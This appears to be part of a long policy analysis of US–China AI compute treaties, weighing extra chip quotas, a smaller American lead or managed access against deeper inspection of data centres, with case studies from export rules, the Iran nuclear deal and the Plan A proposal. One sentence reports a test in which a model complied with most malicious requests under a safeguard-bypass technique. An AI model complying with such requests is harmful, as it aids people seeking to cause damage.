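A state that is already cheating has more to lose from deeper inspection. Suppose B has hidden 0.8 million H100-equivalents, giving it 2.8 million in total at depth 1. Under the deeper option, it could hold at most 2.85 million: its 2.65 million quota plus the 0.2 million that inspectors might miss. But B considers the inspection itself as bad as losing 0.6 million, so the deal would be worth only 2.25 million to B, and it would refuse. To persuade B, A would have to offer 1.2 million of extra quota, which is more than the 0.7 million that inspection is worth to A.

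B would refuse an offer of 0.65 million whenever it was hiding more than 0.25 million. If it was hiding 0.2 million or less, it would accept, keep the hidden chips and take the extra quota. Acceptance is therefore evidence against a large secret stockpile but not against a small one. A cheat could also accept and move its extra work to rented chips abroad, where the inspectors wouldn't see it.

Refusal is harder to interpret, because an honest state that fears inspection makes the same choice as a cheat. Suppose A thinks there is a one-in-five chance that B has a large secret stockpile. If every such cheat refuses, and a quarter of honest states also refuse because they value secrecy too much to accept, a refusal raises the chance to one in two. A might respond with more satellite coverage or a demand for talks, but if it treated every refusal as proof of cheating, it would be wrong half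 the time.

Honest states would foresee that suspicion, and some would accept deeper inspection to avoid looking guilty, even if the extra quota did not make up for the burden. The menu would then be less voluntary than it appears. A could reduce the pressure by promising that the shallow option carries no penalty beyond the smaller quota, though its intelligence services would probably still find the choice suspicious.

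### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States wrote something close to a compute menu into its export controls in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, published the AI Diffusion Rule as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Companies from 18 close allies and partners could buy advanced AI chips almost freely, and buyers in China and other countries under a US arms embargo could expect a refusal. Everyone else faced a set of rising allowances, which the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave in numbers of chips.

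| Buyer | Allowance | What the United States required |
|---|---|---|
| A small buyer | About 1,700 chips a year | A certificate that the buyer was within the limit |
| A whole country, by default | 50,000 chips through 2027 | A licence for each sale |
| A country whose government signed an arrangement with Washington | Up to 100,000 chips | Cooperation on export controls, energy and technology security |
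| A validated national company | Up to 320,000 chips by 2027 | Security standards, regular chip accounts, audits and outside assessment |

The law set its limits in units of processing power. The White House's conversion works out at about 15,800 units per chip, which matches an H100, so the table can be read in H100-equivalents. The default allowance for a whole country was smaller than the capacity of one Huawei data centre, at Horinger, which has 81,000 H100-equivalents.

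A validated company could hold more than six times as many chips as a country that stayed with the default quota. The company's allowance was also separate from the country's, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Three such companies could therefore have together installed 960,000 chips in one country without using any of that country's quota.

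In return, the company had to report twice a year how many chips it had at each site and any it had lost or resold. It had to open its records and buildings to American auditors, log how customers used its systems, and pay an accredited assessor to check its security every year. The rules also required guard patrols and banned windows in server halls. In a treaty, this would be roughly depth 2, with some of the records needed for depth 3. A company could qualify only if its government also had an arrangement with Washington.

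The bureau explained that the default limits would encourage companies to seek validated status, but it also limited validated companies to protect the American lead. A validated company's allowance in each country started at about 40,000 chips in early 2025 and rose in steps to 320,000 in 2027. The bureau chose these numbers to stay about 12 months behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need, so even the most open foreign company would have received more compute without catching up.

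Several features made this exchange easier than one with China would be. The United States controlled the supply, so it could set a low default and present the larger allowance as a privilege. It didn't have to admit foreign inspectors in return. Washington's main worry about hidden compute was that buyers might pass chips on to China, and a buyer with no plans to do so had little reason to fear an audit. Washington did not offer this choice to China, the country whose compute it most needed information about.

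No company ever had to choose, either. Most of the duties were due to begin on May 15, 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and from American partners, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. The formal repeal came only on November 19, 2026. The rule is therefore evidence that officials considered a menu practical to write, but not of how many governments would have accepted the deeper terms. The protests suggest that some governments resented being listed at all.

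### Current American export terms

The repeal was part of a new regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which relies more on licences and threats than on allowances. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. They also need one for any data centre abroad that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing power, or about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above that threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

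The new regulation keeps one small exchange of information for access. American-owned companies in the five countries are exempt from the licence requirement if exporters report the transactions. The incentives for governments are mostly negative. The bureau is considering import restrictions and tighter chip controls for countries that tolerate evasion.

The nearest thing to an offer to China came in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began considering licences for H200-class chips case by case. Some of the conditions were meant to give Washington more information about what it was exporting. The bureau also wanted to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The policy exchanged chips for some transparency, although the information concerned the exported goods and not China's total stock.

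Bessent's remark in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s shows that the offer had limited appeal, though not necessarily because of the transparency terms, since China was also trying to replace American chips with its own. The remark also exposes a weakness in offering a larger quota for deeper inspection, because permission to hold more chips is of little use to a state that can't obtain them. If Epoch AI is right that a shortage of memory will hold back Chinese production, Beijing might be unable to fill an extra 0.65 million for some time. Washington would then have to relax its export controls to make the extra quota useful. If Chinese factories do better than Epoch AI expects, the extra quota becomes more valuable to Beijing without Washington having to sell it any chips.

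### The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran

The best-known agreement to combine an allowance with close inspection is the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. Uranium enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the same centrifuges can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. The UN Security Council had demanded that Iran stop enriching, but the United States and five other powers agreed to accept a limited programme. Iran could run about 5,000 of its roughly 19,000 centrifuges and keep 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67%, compared with around 90% for weapons-grade uranium.

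In return, Iran gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) unusually deep access. Inspectors could visit the enrichment plants daily and monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts and the mines that supplied the uranium. If Iran disputed a request to visit a suspicious site, a procedure limited the delay to 24 days. Iran would have needed a complete secret supply chain to cheat on a large scale, which made a declared programme easier for the United States to tolerate. American officials estimated that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb, compared with two or three months before the deal.

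Iran accepted inspections mainly in return for relief from economic sanctions, and its quota allowed fewer centrifuges than it already had. But the quota still mattered, because Iran had long insisted on its right to enrich and would probably have rejected the same inspections with a quota of zero. B would start with a quota equal to its present holdings, so extra compute would have to be its main incentive to accept deeper inspection, as sanctions relief was for Iran.

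President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was within its limits. Iran kept to them for about another year, then exceeded its stockpile and enrichment limits in 2019. It ended the additional inspections in February 2021 and began enriching to 60% that April. The allowance and the inspections broke down together, as one would expect when each was agreed in return for the other. By June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%.

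That month Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Iran has not let inspectors back into them since. UN sanctions returned in September 2025, after Britain, France and Germany triggered the deal's procedure for restoring them. A new war began on February 28, 2026, and brought further strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

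The IAEA can no longer say how much enriched uranium Iran has or where it is, according to a confidential agency report quoted in *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (Liechtenstein, 2026). As of November 2026, inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter. The United States and its European allies accused Iran of "stonewalling" and argued that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning. Iran says normal inspections are "materially impracticable" while it is under attack (Press TV, *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression*, 2026).

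We can't conclude that inspection caused the bombing. Western governments had publicly exposed the underground plant at Fordow in 2009, six years before the deal, so the attackers didn't need inspectors to find it. It isn't publicly known whether inspectors' reports helped them with the details. Iran had also broken the enrichment limits long before the strikes, though only after Washington had reimposed sanctions.

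The case is still relevant to how large a quota B would demand in return for inspection. Any government considering inspection can see that Iran opened its plants, lost the promised sanctions relief and later lost the plants. In the example, the exchange fails if B's cost of inspection rises from 0.6 million to just over 0.7 million. A state that feared similar treatment could easily revise its estimate by that much, especially since it could not take back what inspectors had learned.

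The bombing also reduced what outsiders know. Before June 2025, the IAEA could estimate the size of Iran's most sensitive stockpile to within kilograms. Afterwards, the whole stockpile became the equivalent of hidden compute. This should make Western governments willing to offer more in return for inspection, but the attacks have also given Iran more to lose from being inspected, and the two sides have not yet agreed on terms.

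### Paying for past secrecy

A menu that offers more quota where inspection uncovers more would reward states for having been hard to monitor. If B spent the year before negotiations dispersing its chips, so that A had to allow for 1.5 million hidden ones instead of 1 million, the most A could offer would rise from 0.7 million to 1.2 million, even though inspection might be no more burdensome for B than before.

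A third state, C, also has 2 million H100-equivalents but has always published its data centres. A already knows that C could be hiding at most 0.2 million, and inspection would not reduce that figure. In separate negotiations, A would therefore offer C no extra quota. C would end up with a quota of 2 million and B with 2.65 million, purely because C had been open from the start.

A can avoid this by offering every state the same quota for the same depth of inspection, whatever its history. The Diffusion Rule worked this way, with the same default limit for every country in the middle group. B would then gain nothing by becoming more secretive, and C would receive the same 2.65 million as B. But A would give C 0.65 million and learn almost nothing in return. If the treaty included many open states, A could lose more this way than it gained from the secretive ones. A would give up less if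 it bargained with each state separately and used only estimates from before the talks began. This would be less fair, but it would at least stop states from hiding more chips to get a larger quota.

Another possibility is to lower both quotas but keep the difference between them. A could offer 1.35 million at depth 1 and 2 million at depth 2, so that B would keep its present holdings only if it accepted deeper inspection. This looks like a penalty for secrecy rather than a reward for openness, but B would choose between the two options in the same way. It would be less willing to join at all, because under the deeper option it would bear the full 0.6 million loss from inspection and get no extra compute in return. It would sign only if it expected to do even worse without a treaty. The United States could set low defaults in 2025 because its customers had few other places to buy such chips,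 but it has less of that power over China, which makes its own.

If a state can refuse inspection, a treaty probably can't avoid rewarding its secrecy with some extra quota. State A may resent this, but withholding the extra quota would not reveal the hidden chips. The objection to rewarding secrecy is stronger when the state has broken an earlier promise of openness, because rewarding that state would encourage others to break theirs.

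### More compute in total

A larger quota for B also raises the total compute the treaty permits. In the example, declared compute rises from 12 million to 12.65 million chips, while the most the two states could actually hold falls from 13 million to 12.85 million. If the ceiling is meant to protect A from a secret surge by B, the lower worst case is an improvement. If it is meant to slow AI development everywhere, as Scher and colleagues want, the treaty has made things worse whenever B was honest, because 0.65 million more chips may now run and there were no hidden chips to remove.

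The increase is small compared with the growth the ceiling prevents. Without the ceiling, if B's compute grew at the global rate of 3.3-fold a year, it would go from 2 million to 2.65 million in less than three months. The exchange would therefore undo less than three months of the ceiling's effect, and would do so only once, provided that B could not trade the same access for another increase at the next review.

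But A would have to exclude itself from the larger quotas. If every party that accepted depth 2 could expand by the same proportion as B, A's quota would rise to 13.25 million and the total to 15.9 million. A fixed addition of 0.65 million for each state would be less damaging, but A would still receive extra compute that it did not need as compensation. To hold the total at 12 million, A would have to give B the 0.65 million from its own quota, which would reduce A's quota to 9.35 million and change the ratio between the two states.

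## A smaller lead in return for the weaker side opening up

A larger quota compensates State B with chips. A treaty could instead compensate B for accepting deeper inspection by reducing State A's lead. State A would bear the burden of this concession, but it could make it without giving B any chips, because switching off some of its own also lowers the ratio of A's chips to B's.

### Three ways to reduce the lead

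Raising B's quota from 2 million H100-equivalents to 2.65 million cuts A's lead from 5:1 to about 3.8:1. A could reach the same ratio by cutting its compute by about 2.45 million, or by transferring about 0.51 million of its quota to B, which would leave the total at 12 million. The table assumes that B accepts inspection depth 2 in return, at which inspectors count chips on site and B could hide only 0.2 million.

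| Millions of H100-equivalents | Before, at depth 1 | Raise B | Cut A | Transfer from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's compute | 10 | 10 | 7.55 | 9.49 |
| B's declared compute | 2 | 2.65 | 2 | 2.51 |
| Total declared | 12 | 12.65 | 9.55 | 12 |
| Declared lead | 5:1 | 3.8:1 | 3.8:1 | 3.8:1 |
| The most B could really hold | 3 | 2.85 | 2.2 | 2.71 |
| Lead that A can rely on | 3.3:1 | 3.5:1 | 3.4:1 | 3.5:1 |

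If A holds *a* chips, B holds *b* and the two agree on a lead of *r*, they can raise B's holdings by *a*/*r* − *b*, cut A's by *a* − *rb*, or transfer (*a* − *rb*)/(1 + *r*) from A to B. The cut is always *r* times the raise, so here A would have to switch off nearly four chips to match the effect of one extra chip for B.

Declared world compute rises by 5% if B receives more, falls by 20% if A cuts, and stays the same under a transfer. Scher and colleagues, who want AI development to slow everywhere, would therefore have reason to prefer the cut.

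The three methods give A nearly the same reliable lead, measured as a ratio. That lead is slightly better than at depth 1, because A gains more from the certainty of counting chips than it loses through the concession. But cutting A's quota would idle a quarter of its compute, about $74 billion of hardware at an assumed $30,000 a chip, and the owners would expect compensation. Raising B's quota would idle none of A's chips, but A would face a better-equipped rival.

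B's view depends on what it wants compute for. If it mainly fears A's power, the cut to A's quota is attractive because it reduces B's shortfall from 8 million chips to 5.55 million, whereas raising B's own quota reduces it only to 7.35 million. If B wants chips to run factories and hospitals, the cut gives it nothing. Depth 2 is as bad for B as losing 0.6 million of its own chips, so B would accept the cut only if removing one of A's chips were worth at least a quarter as much to it as gaining one of its own. For the transfer, the threshold is about a sixth.

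For A, inspection is worth as much as B having 0.7 million fewer chips, so A would cut 2.45 million of its own only if losing one chip were no worse than B gaining 0.29 of one. Companies that earn money from their chips would presumably consider the loss worse. The raise is the easiest option to agree on, unless the treaty's main purpose is to slow AI down.

Growth makes it easier for A to give up part of its lead. If both states' compute were growing 3.3-fold a year and A stopped adding compute for just under three months, its lead would fall to 3.8:1 without either state scrapping any chips.

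### The terms of AI 2040: Plan A

The most ambitious proposal to reduce the American lead would do so entirely through growth. *AI 2040: Plan A* was published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that had earlier published the scenario *AI 2027*. The group presents Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the plan, the United States and China agree around 2029 to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040.

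Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, set out four principles in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*:

- Buy time, by banning the very rapid progress that could follow once AI systems automate AI research.
- Make research totally transparent. Developers publish their training methods and what they do in their research data centres, though data centres that serve customers stay private.
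- Spread AI broadly, so that companies in several countries can catch up with the leaders.
- Keep progress reversible, so that the two states can destroy the data centres built under the deal if it collapses.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author wrote some of the scenario, explains the inspections. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones, and move almost all of them to data centres that the other side's auditors can enter and monitor. This would be roughly depth 3. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring technology will take one or two years to develop, while Harack and colleagues allow five.

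The lead shrinks far more than in the example. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* gives the scenario's division of world compute.

| | United States | China | Rest of the world | US lead over China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 80% | 8% | 12% | 10:1 |
| 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% | 1.75:1 |

Forethought calculates that total compute grows about 10,000-fold between 2030 and 2040. On these shares, American compute would still grow more than 4,000-fold and Chinese compute 25,000-fold. The United States' share falls by 45 percentage points, of which 33 go to third countries and 12 to China. If the United States gave up only the 12 points that go to China, it would keep a 3.4:1 lead over China.

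Kokotajlo says "we're not giving up our compute lead", while Forethought says China nearly catches up. Both descriptions fit a fall in the American lead from 10:1 to 1.75:1, but an American negotiator would probably find Forethought's more informative. Kokotajlo adds that the authors have no strong view on the exact terms and that negotiators could make them less generous to China.

The plan depends on growth to make these terms tolerable. Without growth, reaching a lead of 1.75:1 would take 30% of American compute if done by transfer and more than 80% if done by cuts. Some sympathetic critics would rather restrict compute. One contributor to the scenario, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, preferred heavy limits on the supply of chips, which might gain 15 to 30 years. Forethought also leans towards pausing the growth of compute first. Under either approach, American companies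 would have to make much more visible sacrifices to reduce the lead.

### Giving up the lead in methods

Kokotajlo thinks the serious concession is the loss of the American lead in algorithms. In the example, if A publishes its better methods and B adopts them, A's effective lead falls from 15:1 to 5:1. Reducing the lead in chips then lowers it only to 3.8:1.

The published methods are worth 4 million extra chips to B, while B loses the equivalent of 1.1 million from inspection at all three depths. A would therefore have given B more than three times what B loses from inspection, before any change in quotas, and would have good grounds to ask for something in return. Kokotajlo describes the compute advantage that the United States keeps in the scenario as a concession of this kind by China.

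Publishing also removes one of A's main objections to depth 3, since the methods inspectors might steal would already be public. (Plan A keeps the finished models' weights secret.) But publishing makes the loss certain, so A's expected loss rises from 1.2 million chips to the full 4 million. Plan A proposes publishing mostly for safety reasons, in the expectation that outside researchers will find dangerous practices and hidden biases that a few inspectors would miss.

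A could also publish less. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, estimates how much AI progress a secret project could use under three levels of openness.

| Research rules | Progress a secret project could use | Safety-relevant information the outside world receives |
|---|---|---|
| Developers publish all training code and algorithms | 38% | 90% |
| Isolated auditors pass on agreed safety information | 24% | 40% |
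| Isolated auditors send out almost nothing | 7% | 0% |

These are one person's rough estimates, but they suggest the middle option would withhold more than half of the useful information from the public and reduce leaks by only about a third.

### Trading compute

By the mid-2030s, the governments in Plan A limit economic growth to one doubling a year through a cap-and-trade scheme, which fixes total compute and lets permit holders trade within that limit. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes auctions of permits for new compute and robots. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the scheme might also cover consumer chips if their production looked likely to roughly double from its present level.

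Quota trading could undo an agreed lead. If A transferred 0.51 million of its quota to B and A's companies then bought it back, the lead would return to 5:1 and B would in effect have opened up to inspection in return for money. B might be happy with that. But if the smaller lead was supposed to make B feel safe enough to admit inspectors, the treaty would have to restrict quota sales between the two states.

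### The authors' odds

The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5–20%. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

*Five counterintuitive insights* gives a 95% chance of a great future if governments carry out a ten-year version of the plan well, 20% if nobody slows down, and 50% if a slowdown relies on harsh compute caps with no exceptions for safety research. On those figures, such caps would achieve less than half of the plan's improvement over no slowdown. The rest would depend on what governments and researchers did with the time and the information, and compute ratios affect that only indirectly.

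### The case for keeping the lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States should widen its lead over China. The company, which develops the Claude models and competes with Chinese developers, wants Washington to stop chip smuggling, end Chinese firms' access to foreign data centres, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and act against distillation. It says these steps could put American models 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028.

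The paper argues that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI for censorship, surveillance and hacking, and that better AI would let it repress people with fewer human enforcers. Military advantages could also appear quickly, since a government could field a new capability within weeks. Anthropic gives the example of its own Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had prepared a defence.

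Anthropic also argues that a lead compounds. Developers with more chips can run more experiments, find better algorithms and use their models to speed up the next round of research. A compute concession that looked modest when negotiators agreed to it might therefore shrink A's lead much more later.

The safety argument is the most direct challenge to Plan A. When rivals are close, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic adds that the developers who would catch up have weaker safety practices. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. In a US government test using a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

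A's compute lead gives a rough measure of how long B would need to catch up. If A stopped expanding and B's compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, B would catch up in ln *L* / ln 3.3 years, where *L* is the ratio of A's compute to B's.

| Lead | Time before B catches up in compute |
|---|---|
| 10:1 (before Plan A) | 23 months |
| 5:1 (the example) | 16 months |
| 3.8:1 (after the exchange) | 13 months |
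| 1.75:1 (Plan A in 2040) | 6 months |

In the example, the exchange would make A lose about three months in which it could otherwise have paused for safety work and stayed ahead, compared with about 17 months under Plan A.

National totals may overstate the time A has. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, written to accompany *AI 2027*, points out that AI progress depends on how much compute a single project can use. It put Google at about 15% of the world's advanced compute, or a fifth of the American share, while the scenario had China combine two-thirds of its compute in one national project. With the same proportions, A's largest company in the example would have 2 million H100-equivalents and B's national project 1.33 million, a lead of 1.5:1. Raising B's quota to 2.65 million would reduce that to about 1.1:1, so a concession that looks small in national totals could almost eliminate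 the lead of A's largest project.

These calculations are most worrying for A if the race continues. Under a working ceiling, B's compute cannot keep growing 3.3-fold a year, and the agreement, rather than A's lead, provides the time for safety work. A lead also helps safety only if someone uses it to slow down, and American companies may be reluctant to do that while competing with each other. A lead in compute converts poorly into a lead in time. Anthropic estimates that American models are at least several months ahead, which could be far less than the compute lead would suggest.

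Anthropic attributes China's small gap with the United States in AI to smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation. Kokotajlo agrees that Chinese progress depends heavily on copying, but concludes that the most effective way to slow China is to slow the United States. He suggests that American developers spend 20% of their compute on research, down from perhaps half. If A made this cut while B continued to spend half, A's lead in research compute would fall from 5:1 to 2:1. If A did so unilaterally, it would give up much of its lead without getting any inspection in return.

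The two sides also disagree about when to negotiate. Anthropic supports talks with China on AI safety but expects them to go best when the American advantage is large. Kokotajlo's prediction that Beijing will want a deal once it realises it can't catch up partly supports that view. But a larger lead gives the weaker side more to hide, as it did when Khrushchev refused Open Skies. A wider lead might therefore give A more to offer but make B less willing to open up.

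Forethought supports the basic logic of Plan A but worries that China would be much better placed in any race that followed the deal. It would like a version that keeps more of the present balance. In the example, A could offer a lead of 4.5:1, which would give B only 0.22 million more chips. B needs 0.6 million, so A would have to make up the difference in another way, perhaps by making inspection less harmful.

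### Selling H200 chips for money

The United States has already let China buy compute without asking to inspect Chinese data centres. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. The chips passed through the United States so the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

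Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest reported quarter, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). The US government's share would be about $600 million. At $30,000 a chip, the sales come to about 80,000 H100-equivalents. At the same price and government share, the 0.65 million H100-equivalents that B receives for accepting depth 2 would have earned Washington about $4.9 billion. A defence ministry might reasonably prefer the chip counts to the money, although Beijing might not have offered them.

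Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on November 17, 2026 that the company had stopped shipping the chips to China, which put the licensing arrangement in doubt, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). American approval was still in place, but Washington had issued tighter export rules the day before. Begeek's *Nvidia met fin à ses ventes de puces H200 en Chine* (2026) reports that China had also been accepting fewer and fewer deliveries.

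Selling for money had one practical advantage, because each sale was complete once the buyer had paid. Inspectors have to keep coming back, so A would want to have something it could withhold. At 80,000 chips a quarter, delivering 0.65 million would take about two years, and A could stop deliveries if B turned inspectors away.

### Whether China would accept the exchange

Washington has not offered China a smaller lead in return for inspection, so the evidence about Beijing's preferences is indirect. Chinese companies want more compute. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge". The government's declining interest in H200s suggests it cares more about making its own chips than about quickly narrowing the American lead by buying American ones. The companies would get most of the benefit from extra compute,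 but the government would decide whether to admit inspectors, and its military and security services would bear much of the exposure.

China may also care more about how much compute it has than about how far behind it is. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to apply AI across the economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. If so, Beijing would gain little from an American cut and would prefer a higher quota, provided it could obtain the chips to fill it.

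Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably believe that their position will improve with time, and that they will not want a deal as long as they believe this. Wu Hequan's forecast supports that belief. Under it, the American lead in general computing would fall to about 1.5:1 by 2030 if the American share stayed the same, without China admitting any inspectors. Epoch AI's much lower forecasts for Chinese chip production would make the offer more attractive to China.

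Beijing might also be unable to keep its promise. Kokotajlo warns that, because of smuggling, the Chinese government may not know where all its own chips are. It could agree to full openness in good faith and still fail to account for hundreds of thousands of chips.

American politics also limits the offer. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the more likely a concession is to attract Beijing, the less likely Washington is to accept it. Friedman also notes that private companies own the American data centres and that a formal treaty would need the Senate's consent. An American president could therefore promise a smaller lead and be unable to provide it, even as inspections in China began.

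The best reason to think B might value a smaller lead above secrecy is that it could make inspection less harmful to B. B fears partly that inspectors will reveal its weakness, and it would have less weakness to reveal if it were less far behind. Suppose this fear accounts for 0.2 million of the 0.6 million that depth 2 costs B, and shrinks in proportion to the lead. Moving from 5:1 to 3.8:1 would then reduce B's cost by about 0.05 million and the transparency-cost gap from 0.5 million to 0.45 million. The rest of the payment would compensate B for the harm without reducing it, because inspectors would still learn who its suppliers are and where its data centres are. Soviet experience also suggests that the effect is limited, since Moscow remained suspicious of inspection even after it considered itself the military equal of the United States.

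## Managed access to data centres

Compensating State B with a larger quota or a smaller lead leaves most of the harm from inspection in place. A treaty could instead limit what inspectors learn, so that B needs less compensation and has revealed less if the treaty later collapses. Limiting what they learn also adds no chips to the permitted total, does not reward past secrecy, and protects A, which has the more valuable training methods.

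### Rules from the Chemical Weapons Convention

The most detailed managed access rules are in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which lets any member demand that the convention's inspection body, the OPCW, carry out a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The site might be a commercial plant or military base that holds unrelated secrets, so the convention gives the host several ways to protect them.

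The host can first dispute the boundary of the site. It has 24 hours from the inspectors' arrival in the country to propose a different perimeter, which must enclose all of the requested one. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site, the host's perimeter stands. This gains the host some time and distance, but the host can't exclude a building, because it must give access inside the requested perimeter within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country. Meanwhile, the inspectors film and log the vehicles that leave.

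The two sides negotiate what inspectors may see inside the perimeter. The host may remove papers, log off computers and cover equipment ("shrouding" in the convention). It may restrict chemical tests to showing whether banned substances are present. It may also ask for random selective access, in which inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings to enter.

A host that withholds something must make "every reasonable effort" to show its innocence in another way. It might lift part of a cover, or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The host may protect national security but may not use that right to conceal a violation. Inspectors should begin with the least intrusive method that could settle the question, and they may not keep irrelevant material. Their report must assess how much access the host gave.

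Governments have accepted similar rules elsewhere. Under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, inspectors could ask to look through the open doors of certain armoured vehicles to confirm that they could not carry an infantry squad. The *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection*, in British law, let the host cover sensitive equipment inside. The United States applies managed access on its own soil through federal regulations in the eCFR, which provide for officials to remove papers and cover equipment during visits by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

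No member requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so its most demanding procedures are largely untested. But hosts can also manage access during routine visits to ordinary chemical plants.

### Counting chips

An inspector who wants to count chips needs to see surprisingly little of a data centre.

| Step | What the inspector needs to see | What the host can cover or withhold |
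|---|---|---|
| Secure the site | The location and every vehicle exit | Buildings outside the perimeter |
| Count the cabinets | Each hall, on foot | Screens, papers, cable layouts, cooling designs |
| Open a random sample | The number and type of chips in the chosen cabinets | The contents of all other cabinets |
| Prevent double counting | The inspector's own seals on the cabinets | The manufacturer's serial numbers |
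| Report | The total, within an agreed margin | Photographs and notes on anything else |

Suppose a hall has 1,000 cabinets and inspectors open 60 at random on each visit, so B keeps 94% of them closed. If 50 of the 1,000 differ from B's declaration, the inspectors have a 96% chance of opening at least one of those 50 in a single visit. If only 10 differ, the chance is 46%, but it rises above 95% after five such visits.

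Serial numbers are the most difficult item. They could expose B's supply routes, where the burden of inspection is most uneven between the two sides, so B would gain a lot from covering them. But inspectors then couldn't check the chips they find against the manufacturer's delivery records. The inspectors' seals can show that a counted chip has moved, but not that a chip listed in those records never arrived. Sealed digital declarations might let inspectors do some of this checking without revealing every number.

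The chemical convention also limits how often inspectors visit. For many ordinary chemical plants, each country's yearly maximum is three inspections plus 5% of the number of sites it has declared, capped at 20 inspections in total. In the example, this formula would allow four visits a year to B's 20 data centres and eight to A's 100. On average, inspectors could visit each of B's sites 2.5 times as often as each of A's, so B would have reason to ask for a flat percentage.

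Inspectors can count chips without new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Harack and colleagues also advise states to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would leave less to cover during inspections.

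### Confirming what the chips are used for

A visit reveals much less about what the chips are doing than about whether they are there. B could hardly empty a data centre of 100,000 chips within 108 hours while inspectors filmed the exits, but a program that stopped an hour ago leaves little to see. Inspectors need instruments that were already recording before they arrived to check how the chips were used.

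If the treaty only needs to rule out large training runs, the instruments can be simple. Chips that train a large model together usually exchange enormous amounts of data, while a chatbot's answers are small. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. A group that could send only 10 megabytes a second could still answer customers, but it would need about 28 hours to send one full update of a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte per parameter.

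MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* notes that interconnect limits expose only the amount and rate of traffic, so the host can keep its code and customer data private. However, the limits provide less certainty. The method in Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* is intended to make it uneconomic, but not impossible, to train a model at least ten times larger than today's biggest. Better methods of training across distant chips would weaken the limits further.

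Network taps, devices that copy the data passing along a cable, allow a more exact check. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a design for data centres with 100,000 chips or more. Combined with re-running, it would work as follows:

1. A device at the edge of the data centre reads everything that enters or leaves.
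2. It converts each batch of data into a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the data. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the host keeps the data.
3. The inspector later picks some hashes at random, and the host sends the matching data to a secure checking facility.
4. Computers there run the same work again and compare the results with the recorded ones.
5. The inspector receives an answer in an agreed form, such as pass or fail.

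The host doesn't know in advance which records the inspector will pick, so it must be able to justify all of them. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the inspector checks *k* records, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 3,200 checks, an inspector has a 96% chance of catching a host that misreports one record in a thousand, however much traffic the data centre handles.

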